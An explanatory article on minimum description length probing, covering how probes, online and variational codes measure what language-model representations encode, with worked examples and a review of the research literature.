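# Minimum description length probing

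## What a probe measures and how labels become a code

Minimum description length (MDL) probing measures how well the internal vectors of a neural network encode some property of its input, such as the part of speech of each word in a sentence. The result is the number of bits a sender would need to transmit the correct labels to a receiver who already has the vectors. Fewer bits mean that the labels are easier to work out from the vectors. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* as an alternative to the usual practice of training a classifier on the vectors and reporting its accuracy.

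### Probes and their accuracy

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called a representation, for every word it reads. In most modern networks, this vector depends on the sentence as well as the word, so "walk" has different representations in "they walk home" and "a long walk". A linguist would label "walk" a verb in the first phrase and a noun in the second. In ELMo, a 2018 language model that much early probing work studied, each vector has 1,024 numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at such a list whether the network encodes the difference between the verb and the noun, so researchers train another, much smaller model to find out.

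This smaller model is a probe. It is trained on pairs, each consisting of a word's representation and the label a human annotator gave that word. The network that produced the representations stays frozen, so training changes only the probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the representation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each label, and turns the resulting scores into a probability for each label. For "walk" in "they walk home", a good probe might output 0.90 for verb, 0.08 for noun and very little for everything else. Larger probes add one or two hidden layers. Probe accuracy is the share of words in held-out sentences for which the probe gives the correct label the highest probability. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) obtained 97.2% accuracy with a linear probe on ELMo's first layer, using the Penn Treebank, a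 corpus of English news text with 45 part-of-speech tags.

High probe accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech than it seems, because random baselines score nearly as well. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed several LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word, including some with random weights and no training. Probes reached 97.0% accuracy on the best trained network and 93.8% on an untrained one. The gap became wide only when the researchers cut the probe's training data to 1% of the sentences, which gave 94.8% on the trained network and 74.5% on the untrained one.

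Hewitt and Liang randomised the labels instead of the network. They gave each word type (each distinct word, whatever its context) a random tag, and called predicting these tags a control task. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. With only 10 hidden units, the probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 80.6% on the random tags.

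Memorisation explains much of both results. A large probe with plenty of labelled examples can recognise individual words and store a tag for each. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using any information in the representation about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang go further, arguing that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, repeats the caution that high accuracy may reflect the capacity of the classifier.

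So accuracy can separate real structure from random baselines, but only with the right amount of data or the right size of probe. Voita (2020) objects in *mdl probes*, a blog post about the method, that settings tuned until a probe does badly on one control task may not be reasonable for a different property. Less data and a smaller hidden layer both make memorisation harder. A score in bits instead counts memorisation as extra code length, without changing the data or the probe.

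### Sending the labels to Bob

In a setting taken from information theory, Alice holds a dataset of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a representation and each y is one of K possible labels. Bob holds only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob all the labels, without error, in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits she needs is the codelength. Because Bob has the same representations, she needs fewer bits if they make the labels predictable; otherwise she has to send the labels in full. The transmission is hypothetical and serves only to define what the codelength counts.

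Suppose there are four possible labels and Alice sends Bob their codewords with no separators. No codeword can then be the beginning of another, or Bob could not tell where one stops. She could use 00, 01, 10 and 11, at 2 bits each. She could also use 0, 10, 110 and 111, which makes one codeword shorter and two longer. She cannot make all four short, because a codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of the available bit strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than one, a restriction called the Kraft inequality. In the second code, the fractions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly one.

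A set of codeword lengths therefore corresponds to a probability distribution. A label with probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, and a codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L). Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the most important observation of the tutorial. If the four labels occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the uneven code uses 1.75 bits per label on average, compared with 2 for the even one.

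The formula gives a whole number of bits only when the probability is a power of one half. For a probability of 0.90, it gives 0.15 bits, and no single codeword has that length. The fraction still makes sense because Alice encodes the entire sequence of labels as one message, so rounding adds at most one bit in total.

The probe supplies the probabilities. With the output above, Alice pays 0.15 bits to tell Bob that "walk" is a verb. Had the correct label been noun, to which the probe gave 0.08, she would have paid 3.64 bits. If Alice and Bob both have the trained probe p, the cost of the full set of labels is

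L = −log₂ p(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ).

This sum is the cross-entropy loss, which ordinary classifier training already minimises. Most software computes the loss with natural logarithms and averages it over examples, so to get the total in bits, one multiplies by n and divides by ln 2, about 0.693. A mean loss of 0.10 over 950,000 labels comes to roughly 137,000 bits.

Even without counting the bits needed to describe the probe, the code length of the labels is more sensitive than accuracy. Suppose two probes both label 100 words with 100% accuracy, but the first gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.60. Encoding the labels takes 1.4 bits with the first probe and 74 bits with the second. Assigning high probability to a wrong label also adds many bits. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.001, encoding that label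 takes 10 bits.

### Why Bob must also obtain the probe

The sum assumes that Bob has the trained probe, but he does not. Alice trained it on the labels, which Bob lacks, and he cannot decode her bits without it. If we assumed he already had it, the score would be worthless, because Alice could train a probe that memorises the dataset and gives every correct label a probability of 1, and she would then need to send nothing. Grünwald makes the same point about codes in general, noting that anyone who has seen the data can always design a code in which that dataset has the codeword "1".

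An experiment on images shows how much it matters to count the bits that describe the model. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the true labels and also with random ones. Ordinary training lets such a network fit random labels. But when Blier and Ollivier counted the weights as part of the message, the codelength for the random labels settled at that of blind guessing, and the weights contained no information. They also prove that if labels are drawn independently and uniformly at random, any coding procedure has at most a 2^(−δ) chance of saving more than δ + 1 bits over blind guessing.

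A control task gives each word type a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe that has seen the word once can predict its tag the next time. These labels can therefore be compressed, but only if the probe stores the tag of each word in the vocabulary.

Sending every weight of the probe at the usual 32 bits would take Alice far more bits than sending the labels without a probe. One of the probes in Voita and Titov's experiments takes ELMo's 1,024 numbers as input and has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Its roughly 2.07 million weights would take 66 million bits, while the roughly 950,000 training labels of the Penn Treebank take about 5.2 million without a probe. Voita and Titov use two shorter codes. The variational code includes the weights, but only at the precision each one needs. In the online code, Alice sends no weights, and Bob trains an identical probe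 on the labels he has already received.

Both schemes give a length that Alice could achieve, but despite the method's name, neither gives the shortest possible length. Grünwald notes that no computer program can find the shortest description of every dataset, so practical versions of the principle search within a restricted set of descriptions. In probing, the probe family and the code determine that set, and a long codelength may mean only that the probe family suited the representation poorly.

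### The uniform code, the class-frequency code and compression

A codelength grows with the dataset, so it is hard to interpret without a reference point. The usual reference is the uniform code, which treats all K labels as equally likely and ignores the representations. It uses log₂ K bits per label, or n log₂ K bits for n labels. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the measured codelength. A value of 1 means that Alice's message was as long as it would be under the uniform code, and a value of 10 means that it was a tenth as long. Blier and Ollivier's "compression ratio" is the inverse of this measure. Their best code for MNIST took 4.10 kilobits, compared with 199 for the uniform code, which they report as 0.02 and a probing paper would report as 48.5.

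There is another code that ignores the representations. The class-frequency code uses the fact that some labels are more common than others. If label k makes up a share p(k) of the data, this code costs

H(y) = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

bits per label, a quantity known as the entropy of the labels. H(y) equals log₂ K when all classes are equally common and is smaller otherwise. Grünwald illustrates the saving with a string of 10,000 zeros and ones that looks patternless except for having about four zeros to every one. That imbalance alone brings the cost down from 1 bit per symbol to about 0.72.

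The difference between the two codes can mislead readers who treat compression as a measure of the representation's quality. Suppose the task is to say whether a word belongs to a person's name, and 1,000 of 10,000 words do. The uniform code uses 10,000 bits. The class-frequency code uses 3.32 bits for each of those 1,000 words and 0.152 bits for each of the other 9,000, or 4,690 bits in total. Alice must also tell Bob how the classes split, but sending a count between 0 and 10,000 takes only about 13 more bits, so compression is still 2.13.

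If every representation is replaced with the same vector of zeros, the probe can still learn, through its constant terms, to output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for every word. It then reaches 90% accuracy and a compression of up to about 2.1 without any information from the representations.

The remedy is to report the class-frequency codelength as well. If a real representation brought the codelength down to 2,345 bits, its compression would be 4.26, but it would be fairer to say that it halved the length of a code that doesn't use the representation. Voita and Titov describe both codes and then report compression against the uniform one, so their compression figures reflect both the skew of the labels and the quality of the representations. This doesn't affect comparisons between representations on the same labels, where the skew is the same, but it does affect comparisons across tasks.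 If compression is 20 on one property and 4 on another, much of the difference may come from the number of classes and their frequencies.

### The limit that mutual information sets

How far could the best possible representation-reading code go below the class-frequency code? Suppose that the pairs (x, y) come independently from some joint distribution q. Let L(y | x) be the length of the codeword for label y when both parties hold representation x. By the Kraft inequality, the numbers Q(y | x) = 2^(−L(y | x)) sum to at most one over the labels, so they behave like probabilities. The expected cost per label is then

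E[L(y | x)] = E[−log₂ Q(y | x)] = H(y | x) + E[log₂ (q(y | x) / Q(y | x))].

H(y | x) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the representation. The last term is the penalty for using the probabilities Q when the true ones are q. It is never negative, and it vanishes only when Q and q agree. Hence E[L(y | x)] ≥ H(y | x). Subtracting both sides from H(y), the cost of the class-frequency code, gives

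H(y) − E[L(y | x)] ≤ H(y) − H(y | x) = I(y; x).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between labels and representations, so on average a representation cannot save Alice more bits per label than the information it holds about the label.

The bound applies to the complete message, including any bits Alice uses to send Bob the probe. An overfitted probe's loss on its training data can fall below H(y | x), but that loss leaves out the bits Bob would need to reconstruct the probe and decode the labels. The bound also holds only on average, under an assumed true distribution, so a particular small dataset may have a codelength slightly below it by chance. The codelength itself requires no such assumption because it depends only on the data and the code. Jorma Rissanen, who originated the description length principle, wanted statistics done without assuming a true distribution.

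The expected saving over the uniform code can be as large as log₂ K − H(y) + I(y; x). Blier and Ollivier, from whom Voita and Titov take the argument, give the limit as the mutual information I(y; x) alone, which is correct only when the classes are equally common. In the example with the zero vectors, I(y; x) is 0, so the entire saving of 0.53 bits per label comes from log₂ K − H(y).

Mutual information sets the limit, but it doesn't measure how hard the information is to use, so researchers still have reason to use probes and codes. A network computes its representations from the sentence and cannot add information about the labels that the sentence lacked, so by mutual information alone, the raw text would score at least as high as every representation. An untrained network that happened to lose none of this information would tie with the best trained one.

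Two representations can have the same mutual information with the labels but different codelengths. Suppose a text of 20,000 words, half of them nouns, contains 10,000 word types, half of which are always nouns and half never. One representation contains a number that is 1 for nouns and 0 otherwise. Another gives each word type its own arbitrary vector, with no resemblance between those of different nouns. Each determines the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit per label, the maximum for this task. With the noun indicator, a probe needs only a handful of examples to find the rule, and the remaining labels then take almost no bits to send. With the arbitrary vectors, Bob can't use what he has learned about old words to predict the labels of new ones. Alice must send about 1 bit for every type when it first appears, or 10,000 bits altogether, so compression cannot exceed 2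 even if the probe memorises perfectly.

High mutual information between representations and labels is thus necessary, but not sufficient, for a code much shorter than one based on class frequencies. Voita and Titov therefore look for representations from which a simple probe can predict the labels, and they measure this by the total codelength.

### Where the method came from

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarize the minimum description length principle as the view that the shortest description of a dataset provides its best explanation, and they trace it to a 1978 paper by Rissanen. That paper used a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the parameters of a model and then the data encoded with the model's help. The variational code descends from this code. In 1984 Rissanen added prequential codes, in which the sender encodes each item with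 a model fitted to the items before it. Probing papers call these online codes. Wallace and Boulton had begun developing a closely related idea, the Minimum Message Length principle, in 1968.

Hinton and van Camp applied description length to neural networks in 1993, using a variational technique to estimate the joint length of data and weights. Blier and Ollivier later studied description length with modern image classifiers. Voita and Titov take the Alice and Bob setting, the uniform reference code and the formulas for their own two codes from Blier and Ollivier's paper.

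Two groups had already applied related measures to language models in 2019. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume et al., 2019) computed an online codelength for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. BERT, a widely used language model, reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) of 86.5 with a codelength of 102.4 kilobits. A copy with extra training on other labelled tasks had a codelength of only 31.7 kilobits, about a third as long, although its F1 score was barely higher at 87.1. Yogatama and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the copy's earlier practice at answering questions, which let it predict the first block of answers, whereas plain BERT had to encode that block at the uniform rate. Because they fine-tuned whole models, their results measure how quickly a network adapts rather than what its frozen representations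 contain.

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, kept the representations frozen and trained only the output layers, usually on 62 to 4,000 examples. They summarised each learning curve by its highest accuracy and by an average that gives more weight to small training sets. On a task that asks which of two ages is greater, the large version of RoBERTa and a variant of BERT both reached a highest accuracy of 100%, but their weighted averages were 98 and 82, respectively. Talmor and colleagues relate this average to the online code, but it is an average of accuracies and does not measure the length of a message.

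Voita and Titov combined these ideas by applying a full codelength, including the probe, to frozen representations. They also explained why earlier remedies for the problems with accuracy had worked. By cutting the training data, Zhang and Bowman had indirectly tested how quickly a probe can learn the labels, which the online code measures. Hewitt and Liang had shrunk the hidden layer, an indirect test of how small a probe can be, which the variational code measures. The method is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes an MDL probe and derives it from the same two traditions of coding.

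## Computing an online code

The online code is the easier of Voita and Titov's two codes to compute, because it needs only an ordinary probe trained in the usual way. Alice sends the labels in blocks, and before each block she and Bob both train the same probe on the labels he already has. The codelength is the total number of bits needed to send all the blocks.

### The procedure and the formula

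Alice and Bob first agree on everything that determines the trained probe: its architecture, the optimiser and its settings, the stopping rule, and a random seed that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training batches. They also agree on the positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n at which blocks end.

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, at log₂ K bits each.
2. Alice and Bob each train a new probe on all the labels sent so far. With the same data and the same seed, they get identical probes.
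3. Alice encodes the next block using the probabilities from this probe, and Bob decodes it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, each time with the enlarged training set, until Bob has all n labels.

Let p_s be the probe trained on the first t_s labels. The block that follows costs

C_s = −Σ log₂ p_s(yᵢ | xᵢ), with i running from t_s + 1 to t_{s+1},

and the online codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K + C₁ + C₂ + … + C_{S−1}.

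In practice, one researcher does all of this on one computer. For each s, the researcher trains a probe on the first t_s labels, measures its cross-entropy loss on the next block and converts that loss to a total in bits. Blier and Ollivier's printed formula starts the sum one block too early and would count the first block twice, but their pseudocode uses the range given here.

The sum is a valid codelength even though Alice's probabilities keep changing. For any method that predicts each label from the earlier ones, the product of the predicted probabilities is a probability for the whole sequence of labels. These products add up to one over all possible sequences, so the Kraft inequality permits a code with these lengths. Alice encodes every label before any probe trains on it, so a probe that only stores its training labels does not shorten the code unless the same cases come up again.

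### A worked example

Suppose a task has four classes and 1,600 labels, and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. A researcher computes the online code for two representations, A and B.

| Labels | Probe trained on | A, bits per label | A, bits | B, bits per label | B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none (uniform code) | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 1.0 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
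| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.5 | 100 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.3 | 120 | 0.8 | 320 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 labels | 0.2 | 160 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Total | | | 680 | | 1,180 |

The uniform code would take 3,200 bits, so compression is 4.71 for A and 2.71 for B.

The two representations give almost the same code length on the last block, which accounts for only 40 bits of the 500-bit difference between them. The other 460 bits come from labels 101 to 800, where the probe on A learned faster. A researcher who trained both probes on 800 labels and compared them on held-out data would see hardly any difference.

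On a graph of loss against the number of labels sent, each block is a rectangle whose width is its number of labels and whose height is its loss per label. The codelength is the total area. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021), which uses online codes to study datasets rather than representations, describes it as the area under this learning curve. Because the blocks differ in width, an unweighted average of the five losses gives the wrong codelength. For A, that average is 0.8 bits per label, which would imply 1,280 bits instead of 680.

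Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) found a real case of this pattern with image classifiers in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*. They superimposed three handwritten digits in each image, one red, one green and one blue, and used the red digit as the label. Some networks received only the red channel, while others also received one or both of the irrelevant channels. After training on 100,000 examples, the networks did about equally well on held-out images, but the codelength was about 430 bits shorter for the red-only network. The others fell hundreds of bits behind within roughly the first 2,000 examples, while still learning which channels to ignore.

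### Where the blocks end

Ideally, Alice and Bob would retrain the probe after every label, so that each prediction used all the information available. This is impractical because training time would grow with the square of the number of labels. Keeping the probe fixed for a whole block saves time but usually lengthens the code, because retraining within the block could have improved the predictions of its later labels. Perez and colleagues therefore treat the block-wise code length as an upper bound on the label-by-label length.

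Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1 percent of the dataset and roughly double the endpoint for each of the next ten blocks, with the last three ending at 25, 50 and 100 percent. Each later block is about as large as all the earlier ones together, so the probe trained on the first half of the labels encodes the entire second half. The schedule requires ten probes, but their training sets add up to about 100 percent of the dataset, so one pass through all ten takes about as long as one pass through the full dataset.

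Coarser blocks give longer codes. If the blocks in the worked example ended at 100, 400 and 1,600, and each probe kept the same loss on later labels, A's code would be 860 bits long and B's would be 1,700. Compression would fall to 3.72 for A and 1.88 for B, even though the representations were the same. Codelengths are therefore comparable only when they come from the same schedule.

The size of the first block also limits compression. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at the uniform rate, so compression cannot exceed n/t₁ even if every later label takes zero bits. This limit is 16 in the worked example and 1,000 under Voita and Titov's schedule. A long first block also hides early differences between representations. If Alice sent the first 400 labels at the uniform rate, the totals would be 1,080 and 1,320 bits, and the gap would shrink from 500 bits to 240.

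A very short first block gives the first probe almost no training data. On the Penn Treebank, a first block of 0.1 percent contains 950 labels, which is a reasonable start for 45 tags and takes 5.2 kilobits to encode. Voita and Titov also probe a dataset of relations between pairs of words, with 6,851 training examples and 19 classes. In that dataset, 0.1 percent is seven examples, so the first probe is trained on at most seven of the classes it must predict. In the worked example, which has 1,600 labels, 0.1 percent would be one or two labels.

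For small datasets, it is safer to set the first boundary as a fixed number of examples. Perez and colleagues send the first 64 labels with a uniform code and divide the rest into eight blocks, with a constant ratio between successive boundaries. For 10,000 examples, that ratio is 1.88. Blier and Ollivier double the boundary each time, starting from only 8 labels for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes.

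### The order of the examples

Researchers normally shuffle the dataset before dividing it into blocks. In a corpus sorted by source, the first blocks might be financial news and the last ones sports reports, and the codelength would then include the extra bits needed to adapt to each new kind of text. A codelength computed on ordered data is still valid, and Bornschein and colleagues computed one for 37 million photographs in chronological order, using a network that predicted where each was taken. But most probing studies measure how well a representation encodes a property across the whole corpus, and a random order is better for that purpose.

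Shuffling individual words, however, puts some words of a sentence in the training data and others in the block that the probe must predict. Their representations come from the same context, so the probe may benefit from having already trained on part of the sentence. Repeated sentences are a more serious problem, because a probe that has memorised the labels of one copy can encode the labels of the other in close to zero bits.

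Bornschein and colleagues consider a collection that contains every photograph three times. If a researcher sets aside a random tenth as a test set, nearly every test photograph also appears in the training data, and a model that only memorises will look almost perfect. An online code does better because the label of each photograph's first copy still takes the full number of bits to encode, but it only partly solves the problem. If the model were retrained after every label, the labels of the second and third copies would take almost no bits, and pure memorisation could reach a compression of nearly 3.

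The remedy is to shuffle larger units, such as documents or at least sentences, and to keep each unit and any near-duplicates in the same block. No probe then trains on one member of such a group before predicting another. Word types still recur across blocks, and a probe can gain from memorising them. Control tasks measure how many bits that memorisation takes.

Even with a random order, the result depends partly on luck, especially in the early blocks, where a few unusual examples can make up much of the training set. Perez and colleagues therefore repeat the whole computation with five random seeds, which change the order of the examples, the initial weights and the randomness in training, and report the mean and its standard error. Using the same five orders for every representation also helps, because an unlucky start then affects them all alike. One can compute the gap between two representations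 separately for each order, and the spread of these gaps shows whether the ranking is reliable.

Voita and Titov also trained probes with five random seeds to predict part-of-speech labels from each of ELMo's three layers. Which of the upper two layers had the higher accuracy depended on the seed. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The layers' codelengths were well separated with every seed. However, each codelength was computed from nearly a million labels, so this result is only weak evidence that codelengths would be as stable on datasets of a few thousand.

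### When to stop training

Bob can reproduce Alice's probe only if he knows when to stop training it. In ordinary probing, researchers watch the loss on a development set, a separate set of labelled examples, and stop when it no longer improves. Voita and Titov describe such a rule for their standard probes, which the online code reuses. They halve the learning rate after each pass through the data, or epoch, in which the development loss does not reach a new minimum, and stop after four such epochs in a row.

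Bob needs the development labels but doesn't have them, so the codelength, taken literally, should include the bits for sending them. The 96 kilobits that Voita and Titov report for ELMo's first layer cover only the training labels. The Penn Treebank development set contains 40,117 labels, and sending them with the uniform code would take another 220 kilobits, more than twice the published figure.

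Alice can close the gap with far fewer bits by sending Bob only the decisions she based on the development labels, rather than the labels themselves. One bit per epoch, indicating whether the loss reached a new minimum, is enough for Bob to know when to halve the learning rate, when to stop and which weights to keep. Ten probes trained for 50 epochs each would need 500 bits, or about half a percent of the 96 kilobits, but 500 bits would be a noticeable addition for a dataset whose codelength is only a few kilobits.

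Even with those bits included, a large development set affects what the early blocks measure. The first Penn Treebank probe trains on 950 labels, but another 40,117 development labels determine when training stops. Its loss on the next block therefore doesn't show how well a probe could do with only 950 labels in total.

Perez and colleagues avoid the difficulty by setting aside a random tenth of the labels already sent. The probe trains on the other nine tenths, and the loss on the held-out tenth determines the stopping epoch and other settings. Bob can repeat every step. But the first probe trains on about 58 of the 64 labels, which leaves only six for choosing when to stop, so the choice is largely a matter of chance. Anyone who computes an online code with existing software should check and report which labels its stopping rule uses.

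### Overconfident probes

A probe trained on a few dozen examples can usually fit them perfectly, and it then tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 for new examples too. This does little harm to accuracy, but it can make the code very long. Suppose there are four classes and a probe always gives its top label a probability of 0.99, dividing the remaining 0.01 equally among the other three. If the top label is correct 70% of the time, the code averages 2.48 bits per label, more than the 2 bits of the uniform code. If the probe instead gave the same top labels a probability of 0.70 and each alternative 0.10, the average would be 1.36 bits.

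A probe is overconfident if its loss on a block is above log₂ K even though its accuracy is well above chance. The total codelength can hide this because later, larger blocks may offset the high loss, so researchers should check each block's loss separately. Classes missing from the early blocks also cause high losses, because the probe learns to give them almost no probability. The first appearance of such a class may then add ten bits or more to the codelength.

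The usual fix is temperature scaling, in which the researcher divides all of the trained probe's scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which label is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. In their experiments with text classifiers, Perez and colleagues try 1,000 temperatures between 0.1 and 100 and keep the one with the lowest loss on the held-out tenth. Bob can do the same, so the temperature doesn't lengthen the message.

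### Catching up and switching

The bits lost in the early blocks stay in the total, however good the later probes become. Blier and Ollivier trained a network with 13 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. After about 1,000 images, the network needed fewer bits per label than the uniform code, but it had already lost so many bits that its total did not beat the uniform code until 5,000 images. This delay is known as the catch-up problem. A network with one very wide hidden layer did worse, needing more bits per label than the uniform code for the first 10,000 images.

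In a probing study, a large probe can have the same problem on a small dataset. If B's second block in the worked example had taken 3.0 bits per label instead of 1.8, B's total would have been 1,300 bits and its compression 2.46. The extra 120 bits would come from using a probe too large for 100 examples, not necessarily from any property of B.

Alice can avoid most of this loss by switching between models. For each block, she computes the message length under several models, uses the one that gives the shortest message and tells Bob which it was. With M models, naming one takes log₂ M bits per block. If Alice could choose between the uniform code and the probe for each of the four later blocks, the choices would take 4 bits in total and she could send the troublesome block at 2 bits per label, which would bring B's total to 1,204 bits.

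Alice can look at a block's labels before choosing the model that encodes them, because she already has the labels and her message includes the bits that name the model. Perez and colleagues use this method with ten kinds of text classifier, mainly to make the codelength less dependent on any one of them. Naming the chosen models for eight blocks adds only 27 bits.

On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier reduced the codelength from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits by switching among the uniform code, a small network and two versions of the large one. They got 34.9 kilobits with just one network by letting Alice choose how many epochs of training, up to ten, to use for each block. An untrained network predicts almost uniformly, so stopping very early prevents overconfident predictions on the first blocks. On MNIST, where the network learned quickly, neither kind of switching made much difference.

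Choosing the number of epochs in this way suits probes particularly well, because the researcher only has to record the loss on the next block after each epoch and choose the epoch with the lowest loss. This method also removes the need for a development set, because Alice sends Bob the chosen epoch. With up to 64 epochs to choose from, that takes 6 bits per block, or 60 bits for the ten probes in Voita and Titov's schedule. The learning rate must then follow a fixed plan, since Bob has no development loss to adjust it by. Every representation in a comparison should also have the same set of options.

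### Replay instead of retraining

Bornschein and colleagues asked whether training one network continuously works better than starting again for every block. In their method, the network first predicts the labels of a small batch of new examples, and the code length of those labels is added to the total. The network then trains on that batch and on a selection of earlier examples, a practice called replay. Without replay, the network tends to forget what it learned before.

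Picking earlier examples at random is slow when the dataset is too large to fit in memory. Bornschein and colleagues therefore use replay streams, pointers that each read through the stored data in order from the beginning. Most of their experiments use between 25 and 100 streams. Whenever a new example arrives, every stream supplies one old example and moves forward by one. When the sequence reaches length t, each stream also has a 1/t chance of jumping back to the start.

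Jumping to position 1 with probability 1/t makes every past example equally likely to be replayed, although each stream reads the disk in order. Suppose a stream is equally likely to be at any of the first t − 1 positions. If it moves forward, it is equally likely to be at any position from 2 to t. Since it jumps to position 1 instead with probability 1/t, each of the t positions has probability 1/t.

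They also introduced forward-calibration, a version of temperature scaling that needs no held-out labels. It multiplies the network's scores by a single adjustable number before converting them to probabilities. Each new batch is used first to measure the codelength, then to adjust the multiplier slightly, and only then to train the network, so the multiplier is always adjusted on examples the network has not yet trained on. The extra computation is negligible because the network has already produced the scores.

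With these and a few other techniques, Bornschein and colleagues obtained much shorter codes than earlier block-wise studies. They report lengths in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. Their best codelength for CIFAR-10 was 31.9 kilobits, compared with Blier and Ollivier's 45.3. For ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, a standard 50-layer network reached 3.19 megabits, and 2.78 after they tuned its settings by hand, compared with 4.79 in earlier work.

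Replay accounts for less of this improvement than it may appear to. When Bornschein and colleagues left out forward-calibration and two other techniques, the CIFAR-10 codelength was 46.7 kilobits, slightly longer than Blier and Ollivier's. Adding forward-calibration alone saved about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet. The largest saving on CIFAR-10, 18%, came from a way of normalising the weights of convolutional layers, which ordinary probes don't have. The best replay result is only 8% shorter than the 34.6 kilobits that Blier and Ollivier reached by switching.

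A fairer test compares the methods using equal amounts of computation. Bornschein and colleagues ran each one 250 times with random settings on three datasets, and 100 times on ImageNet. Replay gave the shortest codes at nearly every level of computation, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, retraining from scratch did better at high levels. A network that has already trained on part of the data often generalises less well than one trained from scratch on all of it, and they suspect this explains the exception. On CIFAR-100, one of their replay-trained networks ended with an error rate of 32.0% on test images, compared with 28.1% for the same architecture after conventional training.

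For most probing studies, retraining a probe for each block is still the simpler choice. Probes are small, and a doubling schedule takes little more compute than one full training run. If a study needs a finer learning curve, replay is easy to add because the researcher computes the representations only once and can often keep them all in memory. ELMo's vectors for the Penn Treebank training set take about 3.9 gigabytes per layer at 32 bits per number, so the computer can pick earlier examples at random without streams.

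## Computing a variational code and choosing between the two

With the variational code, Alice sends Bob the probe's weights, each only as precisely as the labels require. This code builds on the older two-part code, in which the weights have fixed values.

### Why fixed-precision weights cost too much

If θ stands for all the weights of a probe and L(θ) for the bits needed to send them, the two-part codelength is

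L_two-part = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Ordinary training minimises only the second term. At 32 bits per weight, the first term is very large even for a small probe. A linear probe from ELMo's 1,024 numbers to 45 tags has 46,125 weights, counting the constants, and they take 1.48 million bits. The uniform code for the Penn Treebank takes 5.2 million bits, so compression could not exceed 3.5 even if the labels then took no bits at all. The problem is worse for small datasets. The uniform code for the 6,851 word-pair relations takes about 29 kilobits, which is enough for some 900 weights, fewer than the linear probe needs for a single tag.

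Alice can save bits by rounding. Suppose she and Bob have agreed on a prior, a probability distribution α over the weights, and she rounds every weight to a multiple of ε. The prior then gives a rounded weight θ a probability of about α(θ)ε, so encoding it takes −log₂(α(θ)ε) bits. Each halving of ε adds one bit per weight. As Valpola (2000) points out, a real number has no codelength until someone states the precision, because until then it has a probability density but no probability to compute a codelength from.

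Using one precision for all the weights still makes the code too long. Blier and Ollivier note that for well-behaved statistical models, the codelength grows by about ½ log₂ n bits for every parameter. With n = 950,000 labels, that is 9.9 bits per parameter. The probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 2.07 million weights, which would take about 20 million bits, four times the length of the uniform code. The formula assumes that the data can determine every parameter, which is rarely true of neural networks. Most of a probe's weights hardly affect its predictions, so a good code should use its bits for the few that do.

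### Getting bits back

In the variational code, training produces a distribution β over the weights instead of a single value for each. Usually β gives each weight a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. Graves calls this adaptive weight noise in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*. A wide Gaussian means the weight's exact value matters little. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp use such noise to control how much information a weight can hold.

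The argument for this codelength is called bits-back coding, and *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces it to Wallace in 1990. Suppose Alice also wants to send Bob an unrelated compressed file, whose bits look random.

1. Alice trains the probe, obtains β and divides the possible weights into a very fine grid with spacing ε.
2. She uses bits from the file to draw weights θ from β. For a single weight, choosing a value of probability β(θ)ε uses −log₂(β(θ)ε) bits of the file.
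3. She sends the chosen weight with the prior, at a cost of −log₂(α(θ)ε) bits.
4. She sends the labels, encoded with the probe p_θ.
5. Bob decodes the weights and then the labels. He now has all of Alice's training data, so he can repeat her training and obtain β. From β and θ he works out which bits of the file led to that choice.

Bob has therefore received part of the file at no extra cost, and Alice can subtract those bits from the bill. What remains is log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) for the weights plus the cost of the labels. The spacing ε has cancelled, so nobody needs to choose a precision. Averaging over the weights that Alice might have drawn gives

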